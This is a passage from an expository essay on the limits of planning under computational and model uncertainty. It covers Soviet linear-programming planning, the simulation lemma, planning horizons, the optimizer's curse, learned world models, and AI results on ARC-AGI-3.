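$$(m+n)^{3/2}\, n^2 \log(1/\epsilon).$$

If $m$ and $n$ grow together, the running time rises as $n^{3.5}$. A thousand times as many variables take about 30 billion times as long, so one second becomes roughly a thousand years. Accepting a rougher answer saves little time, because $\epsilon$ appears only inside a logarithm. As far as anyone knew, computing the shadow prices alone was no easier than computing the plan. Splitting the economy into independent parts doesn't work either, because every part draws on the same supply of labor.

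Fixed costs add a further difficulty. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel however few passengers it carries, so its cost doesn't rise in proportion to its load. Problems with fixed costs are generally much harder than linear ones.

If these estimates are right, the Soviet case is a poorer example of the argument than it first appears, because the search would have failed too. Shalizi calls the difficulties with such planning a matter of "scale, not principle", and expects planners to be able to compute more as computing power grows. He thought it would take about 35 doublings of computer speed, or half a century, to make up the factor of 30 billion.

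The thousand-year estimate, though, depends heavily on how fast solving time is assumed to grow with the number of variables. If solving time grew with the square of that number, the same plan would take twelve days. The estimate comes from a worst-case guarantee, and such guarantees have poorly predicted how solvers perform on practical problems. Shalizi acknowledges that the estimate is only an upper limit, although he doubts that economies have the structure that would let a solver beat it by much.

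Some of Shalizi's critics replied that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already shown that central planning is feasible. Cockshott's method calculates the resources $x$ needed for a list of outputs $y$ by solving $Ax = y$, where $A$ describes the technology. If each of the $n$ goods depends directly on only about $k$ others, solving this to within an error $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $kn\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps, which is practical even for a huge economy. But Shalizi points out that the method assumes the planners have already decided how much of everything to make and chosen one way to make each good. The calculation is fast because people have to do most of the planning beforehand, when they build the model.

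#### The facts and the goal

Other difficulties would have remained even with an infinitely fast computer. Factory managers had reasons to lie about their resources and capacities. If the manager in the small example has 180 metres of cloth but admits to only 150, the solver returns 75 towels and 25 sheets, worth 125 towels, which is the best plan for those figures. A better search would not find the other 30 metres, because they are missing from the figures being searched. Shalizi sees no good mathematical way to deal with such lies. That goes slightly too far, since economists have designed rules under which people gain by telling the truth, but such rules work by changing what managers want to report.

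Friedrich Hayek had raised a more general objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that if planners knew all the available means and everyone's preferences, only a problem of logic would remain, but nobody knows all this. Much of the useful knowledge in an economy concerns particular times and places, such as a ship about to sail half empty, and is spread among the people who are there. Some of it can't be turned into statistics. Market prices let people act on facts they have never heard. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users make do with less without needing to know why. Shalizi, who is highly critical of markets in other respects, agrees that they carry information from users to producers without anyone having to track it.

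Part of this obstacle has shrunk since 1945, because computers now record a great deal that only a foreman or a shipping clerk used to know. Machines could also take over the work of cleaning these records. The blog post *Optimizing things in the USSR* mentions a researcher who complained of spending 90 per cent of the time on cleaning data and only 10 per cent on modelling. Speeding up only the modelling could make the whole job no more than 11 per cent faster. This supports the weak version of the argument but gives little support to the strong one, because cleaning data doesn't require waiting for events in the world.

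The planners also need a goal, which the formula expresses as the values $v$. In the small example, if the planners value a sheet at four towels instead of two, the best plan changes from 60 towels and 40 sheets to 60 sheets and no towels. A national plan would need such a value for every product in every place, and no person or committee has real preferences about billions of goods. Kantorovich avoided setting these values by fixing the proportions in advance, say three diapers to every towel, and maximizing the number of such bundles, but somebody still has to choose the proportions.

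A private firm can use profit to decide how many towels a sheet is worth, but a government that plans everything can't, because it sets the prices from which it would calculate the profit. Voting wouldn't solve the problem, because citizens could at most vote on summaries of rival plans, and the officials who filled in the details would make further choices about what matters. Even a plan that everyone had agreed to might disappoint them, since people are often wrong about what they will want. For these reasons Shalizi limits his optimism to cases where planners have good data, a clear objective and a problem of modest size, as at UPS after its maps were corrected and its measures of success revised.

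#### A better algorithm arrives

In November 2026 OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. One is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The number of arithmetic steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables and constraints, however many digits the numbers in the problem have. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) takes its title from the other solution, which shows that in some shapes defined by linear constraints, even the shortest path along the edges between two corners can be extremely long. The simplex method, an older way of solving linear programs, moves along those edges, so it can need an extremely large number of steps on such shapes.

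The new algorithm helps only with the computation, and perhaps not with the main difficulty there. Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years came from the power of $n$ in the running time, not the number of digits in the input numbers, and a strongly polynomial algorithm can still involve a high power of $n$. Even if an algorithm produced the Soviet plan in a second, the planners would still have to decide how many towels a sheet is worth and find out about the other 30 metres of cloth.

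## How errors in the model limit the value of deeper planning

In the small Soviet example, a manager hid a sixth of the factory's cloth, and the resulting one-period plan was worth about a tenth less than the best one. A longer plan can be much more sensitive to errors, because each later step starts from the state the model predicts after the earlier steps. Whether more search with a wrong model adds little or does harm therefore depends on how far ahead the planner looks and how many plans it compares.

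### The simulation lemma

Researchers usually study the effect of looking further ahead in a Markov decision process, which is a partially observable stochastic game with one agent, who sees the full state but can't be sure what an action will lead to. The states $S$, actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ and rewards $r(s,a)$ are defined as before, and the discount factor $g$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed.

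"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened before. A policy chooses an action in every state, and its value $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward it can expect from state $s$ onwards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g},$$

which is 10 at $g = 0.9$ and 100 at $g = 0.99$. The same number serves as a rough planning horizon in steps, since much later rewards hardly count.

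If a planner has the right rewards but slightly wrong transition probabilities $\hat T$, the simulation lemma limits the error in its estimate of a policy's value. The lemma assumes that, for each state and action, the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities of all possible next states add up to at most $e$. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the short standard proof.

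Under a fixed policy, the value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

$$V(s) = r(s) + g\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s)\,V(s'), \qquad \hat V(s) = r(s) + g\sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s)\,\hat V(s').$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels the rewards, and some rearranging gives

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = g\sum_{s'} \big(T - \hat T\big)\,V(s') \;+\; g\sum_{s'} \hat T\,\big(V(s') - \hat V(s')\big).$$

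The left-hand sum is the damage from one wrong step. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every $V(s')$ doesn't change this sum. Subtracting the midpoint of the possible values leaves numbers no larger than $1/(2(1-g))$ in size, so the damage is at most $ge/(2(1-g))$. The right-hand sum is the misjudgment of later states, which is at most $gD$ if $D$ is the largest misjudgment of any state. Therefore

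$$D \le \frac{g\,e}{2(1-g)} + gD, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad D \le \frac{g\,e}{2(1-g)^2}.$$

An $e$ of 0.02 means the model puts 1 per cent of the probability on the wrong next states. The bound is then 0.9 out of a possible 10 at $g = 0.9$, but 99 out of a possible 100 at $g = 0.99$, where it guarantees almost nothing.

The lemma exaggerates, because its proof lets the model misplace a fresh 1 per cent at every step, even after it has misplaced everything. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-e/2)^t$. Their bound is

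$$\frac{1}{1-g} - \frac{1}{1-g(1-e/2)},$$

or about 0.83 at $g = 0.9$ and 50 at $g = 0.99$. It can't be improved, because some very simple cases reach it. The delivery firm could be one. Imagine that its model has a new depot earning 1 million a month for ever, and leaves out a 1 per cent chance each month that the council bans vans and ends the income for good. With a monthly $g$ of 0.99, the firm values the depot at 100 million when it is really worth about 50 million. With a $g$ of 0.9, it would say 10 million instead of 9.2 million. The same small omission halves the value of the long plan and hardly affects the short one.

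A planner that picks the best policy in the wrong model can lose up to twice these bounds, because it may underrate the policy that is actually best and overrate the one it picks. At $g = 0.99$, even the tighter bound, once doubled, allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100.

These are all worst-case results, and worst-case results were a poor guide to what SAT solvers could do. They assume that every error pushes the planner towards a worse choice. If a van ban is equally likely in every city, the firm will overrate them all and may still choose the best one. The lemma also treats the errors as fixed, although a rival who reacts to the plan can create new ones.

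### When a shorter horizon gives a better plan

Long horizons can lead to worse policies in ordinary cases too. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the discount factor that defines the real goal, $g_{\text{eval}}$, from the one the planner uses, $g$. People often shorten the planning horizon by setting $g$ below $g_{\text{eval}}$ to save computing time. The paper shows that if the model comes from limited data, this can also produce a better policy, however much computing time is available.

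The paper attributes this to overfitting. A statistical model with too many parameters fits the noise in its data and then predicts badly. A planner picks whichever policy scores best in the estimated model, and a longer horizon gives it more policies to pick from. With the rewards held fixed, the paper counts the policies that are optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At $g = 0$ there is only one (barring ties), which always takes the largest immediate reward. Raising $g$ never removes a policy from this set, and for $g$ close enough to 1 the set contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies, unless every state offers the same top reward. With ten states and two actions, it grows from 1 policy to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible.

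Call this count $N_g$, and let the planner observe $n$ outcomes of every action in every state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the planner's loss is then at most

$$\frac{g_{\text{eval}}-g}{(1-g_{\text{eval}})(1-g)} \;+\; \frac{2}{(1-g)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A|N_g}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The left part is the price of short-sightedness, which disappears as $g$ approaches $g_{\text{eval}}$. The right part is the price of trusting the data, which rises with $g$ and falls as $n$ grows. The best compromise is usually somewhere in between, and it moves towards longer horizons as data accumulate. As a numerical guarantee the theorem is weak, since with $g_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and $g = 0.5$ the left part alone is 98 out of 100.

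The experiments are better evidence. Jiang's team generated 1,000 random decision processes with ten states, two actions and $g_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$. For each one, they estimated models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 recorded runs of ten random actions, using 1,000 separate datasets of each size, and computed the exact best policy in each model at various values of $g$. On average, the best $g$ rose from roughly 0.4 to 0.65 as the data increased. These values correspond to looking two or three steps ahead when the real horizon is 100. Because the planning was exact, the shorter horizon helped only by limiting how much the planner relied on its model.

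The team also tried the reverse case, in which the rules were correct but the problem was too big to search fully. Their program sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible continuations from the current position. An intermediate planning depth always earned the most, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. A faster computer would therefore have let this program plan further ahead, but extra computing can't do that when the model is estimated from data, because it adds no observations.

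A planner can at least use data to choose how far ahead to plan. Jiang's team split their data into three parts, planned with two and tested on the third. The horizon they selected this way did nearly as well as the best fixed horizon at every dataset size.

How much a short horizon costs depends on the problem. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, use a measure called action variation,

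$$\max_{s,\,a,\,a'} \sum_{s'} \big|T(s' \mid s,a) - T(s' \mid s,a')\big|,$$

which is the most that a choice of action can change what happens next. It runs from 0 to 2. If it is 0, actions affect only the immediate reward, and a planner loses nothing by ignoring the future. Their bound on the planner's loss gets smaller as action variation falls, and also when all states are worth about the same.

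Lefebvre and Durand also studied agents that can't tell some states apart, using 10,000 random ten-state problems and merging the states into fewer and fewer groups. Beyond a certain discount factor, looking further ahead no longer changes the best policy, and this threshold tended to fall as the number of groups shrank. In another test, agents learned to balance a pole on a cart. The longest horizon worked best with accurate sensors, a shorter one could do better with slightly noisy sensors, and no horizon helped when the noise was heavy. These agents learned by trial and error without planning in a model, so this result supports the point about model errors only indirectly.

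Van routing has low action variation from one day to the next, since Tuesday's routes hardly affect Wednesday's parcels, so UPS can safely plan a day at a time. But when a firm chooses a city to operate in, that choice determines its depots, staff and competitors for years. A short planning horizon would protect the firm from errors in its long-range forecasts, but it would also leave out most of what makes the decision important.

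### Errors that feed on themselves

To look several steps ahead, a planner feeds each of the model's predictions back in as the starting point for the next. Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this can go wrong in a simple video game where a spaceship fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. The model's only input is the current image, which doesn't show which way a bullseye in the center is moving. The model can predict everything else perfectly, but one misplaced bullseye produces an image that never occurs in the real game. Because the model wasn't trained on such images, its next prediction is worse, and after a few steps whole targets vanish. The model had the lowest one-step error possible for its type, but it was essentially useless for planning.

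Another model made the same mistakes when given real images but recovered when given its own faulty ones. Talvitie's remedy is to train models to recover by giving them their own flawed predictions as input and the real next image as the correct answer. The method has trouble when outcomes are random. For example, if the model generates tails and the coin lands heads, training counts an error even if the model is perfect.

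Low one-step error was again a poor guide to planning success in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), which tested three versions of a world model, a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe next. At the longer of two planning horizons, the least accurate version scored 80 per cent on a navigation task. The version with about half its one-step error scored 14 per cent, and the version with about a seventh scored 26 per cent, both worse than acting at random. The paper suggests that the more accurate models made the planner favour some actions more strongly, which led it to choose extreme ones.

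Other recent experiments differ on how quickly errors grow. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon on four control tasks and found that the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, planning took three to five times as long as at the default of six, and results on three of the tasks were between 9 and 86 per cent worse. In *InJePA* (2026), a navigating agent succeeded 64 per cent of the time when it planned four steps ahead and 58 per cent when it planned eight. But *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a model whose error after 15 planning steps was only 19 per cent of the error from assuming that nothing moves. Its planner looked just five steps ahead, and the paper attributes the planner's failures to its objective. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four models and found that error grew exponentially in only one.

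Longer steps can also help. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared a chain of short predictions of what a robot would observe with a single long-range prediction. The chain was more accurate up to about one second ahead, but the single prediction was better beyond a second and a half. The firm could likewise plan in years rather than days, which turns a ten-year plan into ten steps. It would then need to know how whole years turn out, and it has far fewer years than days to learn from.

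### The optimizer's curse

A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its value. The more plans a planner compares, the more chances it has to find one whose value the model badly overestimates. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

It arises even if every estimate is right on average. Let plan $i$ have true value $v_i$ and estimated value $\hat v_i$. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, $p$, while the truly best plan is $b$. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof in one line:

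$$\hat v_p - v_p \;\ge\; \hat v_p - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b.$$

The left step holds because $b$ is truly at least as good as $p$, and the right step holds because $p$ has the higher estimate. The last quantity is zero on average, so the disappointment $\hat v_p - v_p$ is zero or more on average.

If all the plans are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the top-rated plan's average overestimate, measured in standard deviations of the error, depends only on the number of plans. It is 0.85 for three plans, about 1.5 for ten, 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million. Searching through more plans therefore increases the average overestimate, though more and more slowly.

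Real differences between the plans reduce the effect, but less than Smith and Winkler first thought. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports an error in their original simulation. For three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published, even though the planner picks the best plan 73 per cent of the time. Errors that all plans share matter less. If the firm overestimates the demand for parcels everywhere, the mistake doesn't favor one city over another.

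A plan can disappoint without leaving the planner worse off. If all plans are equally good, the planner loses nothing by picking an overrated one. If the true values instead vary as widely as the errors, with a standard deviation of 1 each, the best-looking of ten plans is really worth about 1.1 on average, and the best-looking of a thousand about 2.3. The disappointment also roughly doubles, but the planner is better off for having searched more.

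Search does harm when the model is much less reliable about some plans than about others. Suppose the firm knows the exact values of ten familiar plans, again with a standard deviation of 1, so the best is worth about 1.5. It then examines a thousand unfamiliar plans that are all worth nothing, using estimates whose errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The best of these will appear to be worth about 3.2, so the firm will almost always choose it and get nothing. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal makes the same point about charities, where a program can rank above a better one because its estimate is more uncertain. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that planners that use neural networks may also exploit a model's errors and favor plans that would never succeed in reality.

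The premise is therefore too broad. Comparing more plans in a noisy model usually still helps if the errors are similar in size. It can lead to a worse choice when the search reaches plans that the model evaluates poorly. A powerful search is good at finding such plans, because the most overrated plans are likely to be among them.

### Planning with a doubtful model

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat each estimate with some skepticism and shrink it towards what one would have expected beforehand. If plans of a certain type are worth $m$ on average, with variance $\tau^2$, and the estimate has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, the corrected value is

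$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat v - m).$$

In the example with the unfamiliar plans, $\tau^2$ and $m$ are both zero for those plans, so their estimates shrink to zero and the firm goes back to the best familiar plan. Examining more plans then does no harm. But, as Ben-Haim points out, someone has to supply the probabilities. A parcel company can calculate them from thousands of past routes, but a firm whose rival has faced only two newcomers would mostly be guessing. Shrinking also leaves the ranking unchanged if every plan has the same prior and the same error variance, so in that case it corrects the firm's expectations without improving its choice.

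In robust optimization, the planner lists a set of models that might be true, without assigning them probabilities, and picks the plan whose worst result across the set is best. As long as the true model is in the set, more search can raise the guaranteed minimum but not lower it. The drawback is that a wide set makes the planner overly cautious, because it has to prepare for unlikely disasters. Narrowing the set reduces this caution but may exclude the true model.

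Ben-Haim's version measures how wrong an estimate could be before the plan falls short of what the planner needs. If the estimated value is $\hat v$, the required value is $q$ and a typical error is $s$, the margin is $(\hat v - q)/s$. With a 20 per cent chance of a price cut, the firm's expected profit is 6.8 million a year in the larger city and 3 million in the smaller. Suppose typical errors are 4 million and half a million respectively. If the firm needs 2 million to pay its lenders, its margin is 1.2 in the larger city and 2 in the smaller, so the smaller city is safer. If it needs 2.9 million, the margins are about 1 and 0.2, and the larger city is safer.

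Planning over an ensemble means scoring every plan in several models that fit the data about equally well. A plan that exploits an error in one model will do badly in the others, so search becomes useful again wherever the models err in different directions. The amount of computation rises with the number of models. The method fails where all the models share a mistake, for instance if none of them includes a ban on vans.

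A planner can also vary how far ahead it looks from place to place. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a maze of four rooms, with a model that was perfect in three of them and completely wrong in the fourth. A method with a fixed horizon failed. The paper's method learned from experience where the model was wrong, then looked far ahead in the three good rooms and relied on direct experience in the bad one. It had to spend time in the bad room to learn this, and gaining the same kind of experience in a real city would be expensive.

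Re-planning is the most common remedy in robotics. The planner works out a sequence of actions, takes only the first, observes the result and plans again. The agents in *HaM-World* did this at every step, so they never needed an accurate 20-step forecast. Deeper search can then help if each prediction error is small and can be seen early enough to correct. But re-planning requires more computation at every step and does not by itself correct the model. *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems* (2023) finds that when the model is wrong enough, a controller that keeps re-planning may not even keep the system stable.

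Re-planning also requires steps that the planner can reverse or compensate for. The firm can revise its prices every month, but a ten-year lease is a single step, and by the time the firm learns whether it was a good choice, it has spent most of the money. A one-year lease at a higher rent would let it plan again sooner.

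## Learning an unknown model by acting

Every step a re-planning agent takes also gives it evidence about how the world works, which it can use to correct its model or build one from nothing. How difficult this is depends on what the agent doesn't know.

The planner may lack only some numbers. The delivery firm, for example, might know that a lower price brings in more customers but not how many more. Learning such numbers is slow but predictable, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Estimating a probability to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 independent observations, and estimating it to within one point takes about 10,000.

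The agent may also not know the problem's structure, meaning which factors affect which, and knowing some of it in advance can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose ten yes-or-no factors might determine whether the rival cuts its prices. They have 1,024 combinations, and if any rule is possible, the firm must see every combination to learn the rule in full. If the firm knows that only one of the ten factors matters, there are just 20 possible rules (each factor, in either direction), and five well-chosen trials can identify the right one.

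Finally, the agent may never have conceived of some possibilities, as when the firm's model leaves out a ban on vans. Bayes' rule can't repair this, because a hypothesis that isn't on the agent's list in effect has a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by anything gives zero. But evidence can show that every model on the list predicts badly, so that the agent knows to look for new ones. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) describes a game-playing agent built on this idea. It stops learning once its rules predict the game, and starts again if, for example, the same rule fails twice in a row. However, this kind of agent looks for new models only after a failure, and by then the firm may have signed its lease.

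### What a trial costs

A lock with six ten-digit dials shows why faster computing can't always replace trials. It has a million combinations. If it gives no sign until the whole combination is right, each failed try rules out only one combination, and finding the right one takes about 500,000 tries on average, however fast the computer that chooses them. At five seconds a try, that is about a month of trying day and night. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the digits can be found one at a time in at most 60 tries, which takes at most five minutes.

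Prior knowledge also reduces the number of tries needed. A burglar who guesses that the owner used a date of birth from the past hundred years has only about 36,500 combinations to try. But if the lock jams after three wrong tries, the burglar will still almost certainly fail.

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error, researchers have proved lower bounds on the number of trials that no algorithm can beat. Azar, Munos and Kappen showed in 2013 that estimating the value of the best policy to within $\epsilon$ can take a number of observations proportional to

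$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-g)^3\,\epsilon^2},$$

leaving out a logarithmic factor. As before, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $g$ is the discount factor and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound applies even to a learner with a simulator that it can set to any state it likes, whereas an agent in the world first has to get there. Extending the horizon from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the requirement by 1,000, or by 10 if the planner accepts the same error as a percentage of the largest possible value.

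The lock fits this pattern. If someone enters the digits one by one, the states are the 111,111 possible beginnings of a combination, each with ten possible next digits, so there are about 1.1 million state-action pairs. With clicks, the problem separates into six small ones with ten actions each.

These are worst-case results, like the hardness of SAT, and many practical problems give feedback along the way. The firm's first week of orders provides some feedback, but its rival can make it misleading, for instance by slashing prices in one district to suggest that it will fight everywhere.

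### Programs that learn the rules

AlphaZero needed the exact rules of each game, but its successor at DeepMind, MuZero (2020), learned a substitute for them. One part of MuZero's neural network turns the current position into a list of numbers. Another takes those numbers and a possible move, and predicts the reward and the numbers that will describe the next position. A third estimates good moves and the final result, as in AlphaZero. The tree search relies entirely on these predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. It still received the score and the legal moves in the current position. Its largest Atari runs used 20 billion frames per game, about ten years of continuous play.

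DreamerV3 (Danijar Hafner and colleagues, 2023) learns to predict what it will observe, then practises on sequences its own model generates. It handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned only from recordings of human players, who had already done the exploring, and occasionally reached the diamonds without practising in the game.

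Researchers now use the term "world model" for many kinds of system. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies the term to video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. It notes that such models may represent some parts of the world in more detail than others, depending on what the decision requires.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of whether AI systems can discover rules quickly is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games by ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), an agent sees colored grids of 64 by 64 cells and a list of available actions, such as moving, clicking on a cell or, in some games, undoing the last move. Nobody tells the agent what the shapes are, what the actions do to them or what completes a level.

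The scoring makes trials expensive. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the human baseline. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula. If a game has $L$ levels and the agent completes the first $k$, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\cdot\min\big(1.15,\,(h_l/a_l)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l},$$

where $h_l$ is the human baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ is the agent's number of actions. The score also can't exceed the share of the level weights that the agent has completed. An agent that finishes three of four levels as efficiently as people scores 60 per cent, but if it needs twice as many actions, it scores only 15. An early version of the contest was more lenient towards blind searching. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that it allowed up to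 96,000 steps for a single game and used the number of actions only to break ties.

When *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the full test in March, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By July the best verified score was 7.78 per cent. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 per cent on an adapted setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 and 100 per cent on the same two setups, according to ARC Prize's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

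These programs succeeded without trying everything. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on the adapted setup Astra beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules, and used it to plan. When it could also run code, it wrote a small library for one maze game. The library included programs for navigation, combat and patrol movements, and one that compared Astra's predictions with what happened.

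Software around the model can produce much of this ability. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has a language model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything observed so far, and use it to plan. The same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13 per cent on the public games without this system and 95 per cent with it. The higher score uses the better of two attempts on some games, but that could explain only a small part of the difference. The method can also work with modest computing power. The system in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) tests its guesses about the rules with short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed and rejected ones. It scored about 76 per cent on a contest leaderboard using an openly available model,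 one graphics card and nine hours.

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the difficulty in such games lies in finding the rules and how much in using them. It contains 70 text games with hidden rules, such as one where lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many of the games include a sandbox for experiments. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the 70. When the researchers gave it a short description of the rules and the winning condition, but no advice on strategy, it beat 69 and almost stopped using the sandbox. For this model, the missing rules explained nearly all the failures.

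But that gap shrinks as models improve. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 beat 50 of the games without being told the rules. The experiments ended in August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra's results. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, so missing information doesn't explain the remaining failures.

ARC-AGI-3 is still much more forgiving than strategic planning. One game has guards and patrols, but no opponent studies the player and adapts. A player who fails can restart the level and loses only the extra actions. ARC Prize describes the games as requiring action "across long horizons", but its human testers attempted about nine games in 90 minutes. The games are also deterministic, with fixed goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the real world's open-endedness. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, called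 Astra's models of the games impressive but said nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

ARC-AGI-3 removes one of the five conditions for solvers' success, the supplied model, and keeps the other four: helpful structure, no enemy, quick confirmation of success, and failures with minor consequences. Machines can evidently make up for a missing model when the other conditions hold, but the firm choosing a city lacks most of them. The tests also provide little evidence about possibilities that nobody has conceived of, because their designers made sure a newcomer could work out each game. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ARC Prize's next test, which it hopes to launch in early 2027, will concern tasks that need new ideas.

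### Can an agent do without a model?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. If a strategist could work this way, the difficulty of building models would not matter much.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this shortcut doesn't exist for a broad class of agents. They consider an agent that accepts goals made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The theorem states that anyone who can watch which actions the agent chooses for different goals can work out the environment's transition probabilities, with an error of at most

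$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $P$ is the true probability of a particular result.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals, such as getting a certain result at most $k$ times in a series of attempts or getting it more than $k$ times. Its first action reveals which goal it is pursuing. The value of $k$ at which it switches goals shows roughly how likely the result is. The agent's behavior therefore contains these probabilities, even if the agent doesn't store them in a table.

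If an agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals with 11 sub-goals, its behavior must reflect a true probability of 20 per cent to within 19 percentage points. With 101 sub-goals, that margin falls to 6 points, but the margin for an event with a probability of 1 per cent is still 1.5 points, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. In the example of the new depot, leaving out an event that rare doubled the estimated value of a long plan.

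An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no model. Richens and colleagues prove that one can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its behavior, even if it chooses perfectly.

The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment in which transition probabilities never change and the agent can reach every state from every other. A bankrupt firm can't return to its earlier states, and a rival who learns changes the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment.

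Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem in 2024, that an agent which adapts well to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. They assumed that the agent's decisions affect the payoff without altering its other causes, as carrying an umbrella keeps someone dry without changing the weather. Adapting to change takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged world. If the rival's advertising campaigns and price cuts always come together, the firm can plan for both without knowing which leads to the other. But if the council bans outdoor advertising, the firm needs to know whether the price cuts will stop too.

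Both theorems support the view that a strategist can't avoid modelling. They don't show that the modelling must be slow, because an agent may learn from other people's records or written descriptions as well as from its own trials. But Richens and colleagues conclude that where nobody can learn the model in advance, the agent has to learn it as it goes, and its interaction with the world limits how fast it can do so.

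### When the rules change midway

An agent may also learn a correct model that becomes wrong when the environment later changes. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) calls such a change "open-world novelty" and compares it to playing a familiar board game with people who use house rules. Early programs coped poorly with these changes. In the physics games of *NovPhy* (2023), they matched or beat the human pass rate on only one type of change.

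Some changes are easier to notice than others. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) uses games in which a different key suddenly opens the door, or deadly lava becomes safe to walk on. The agent soon notices the first change because the old key stops working. But an agent that has learned never to touch lava may never discover the shortcut across it. A firm can miss a new opportunity in the same way when its existing plan never tests the old assumption.

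*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on computer tasks carried out by typing commands. For each task, the researchers found an assumption behind a successful solution, such as being able to write to a certain folder, and broke it without telling the model. They kept only changes that a capable model could overcome. On the main set of 140 tasks, average success fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but 13 points worse on the altered ones.

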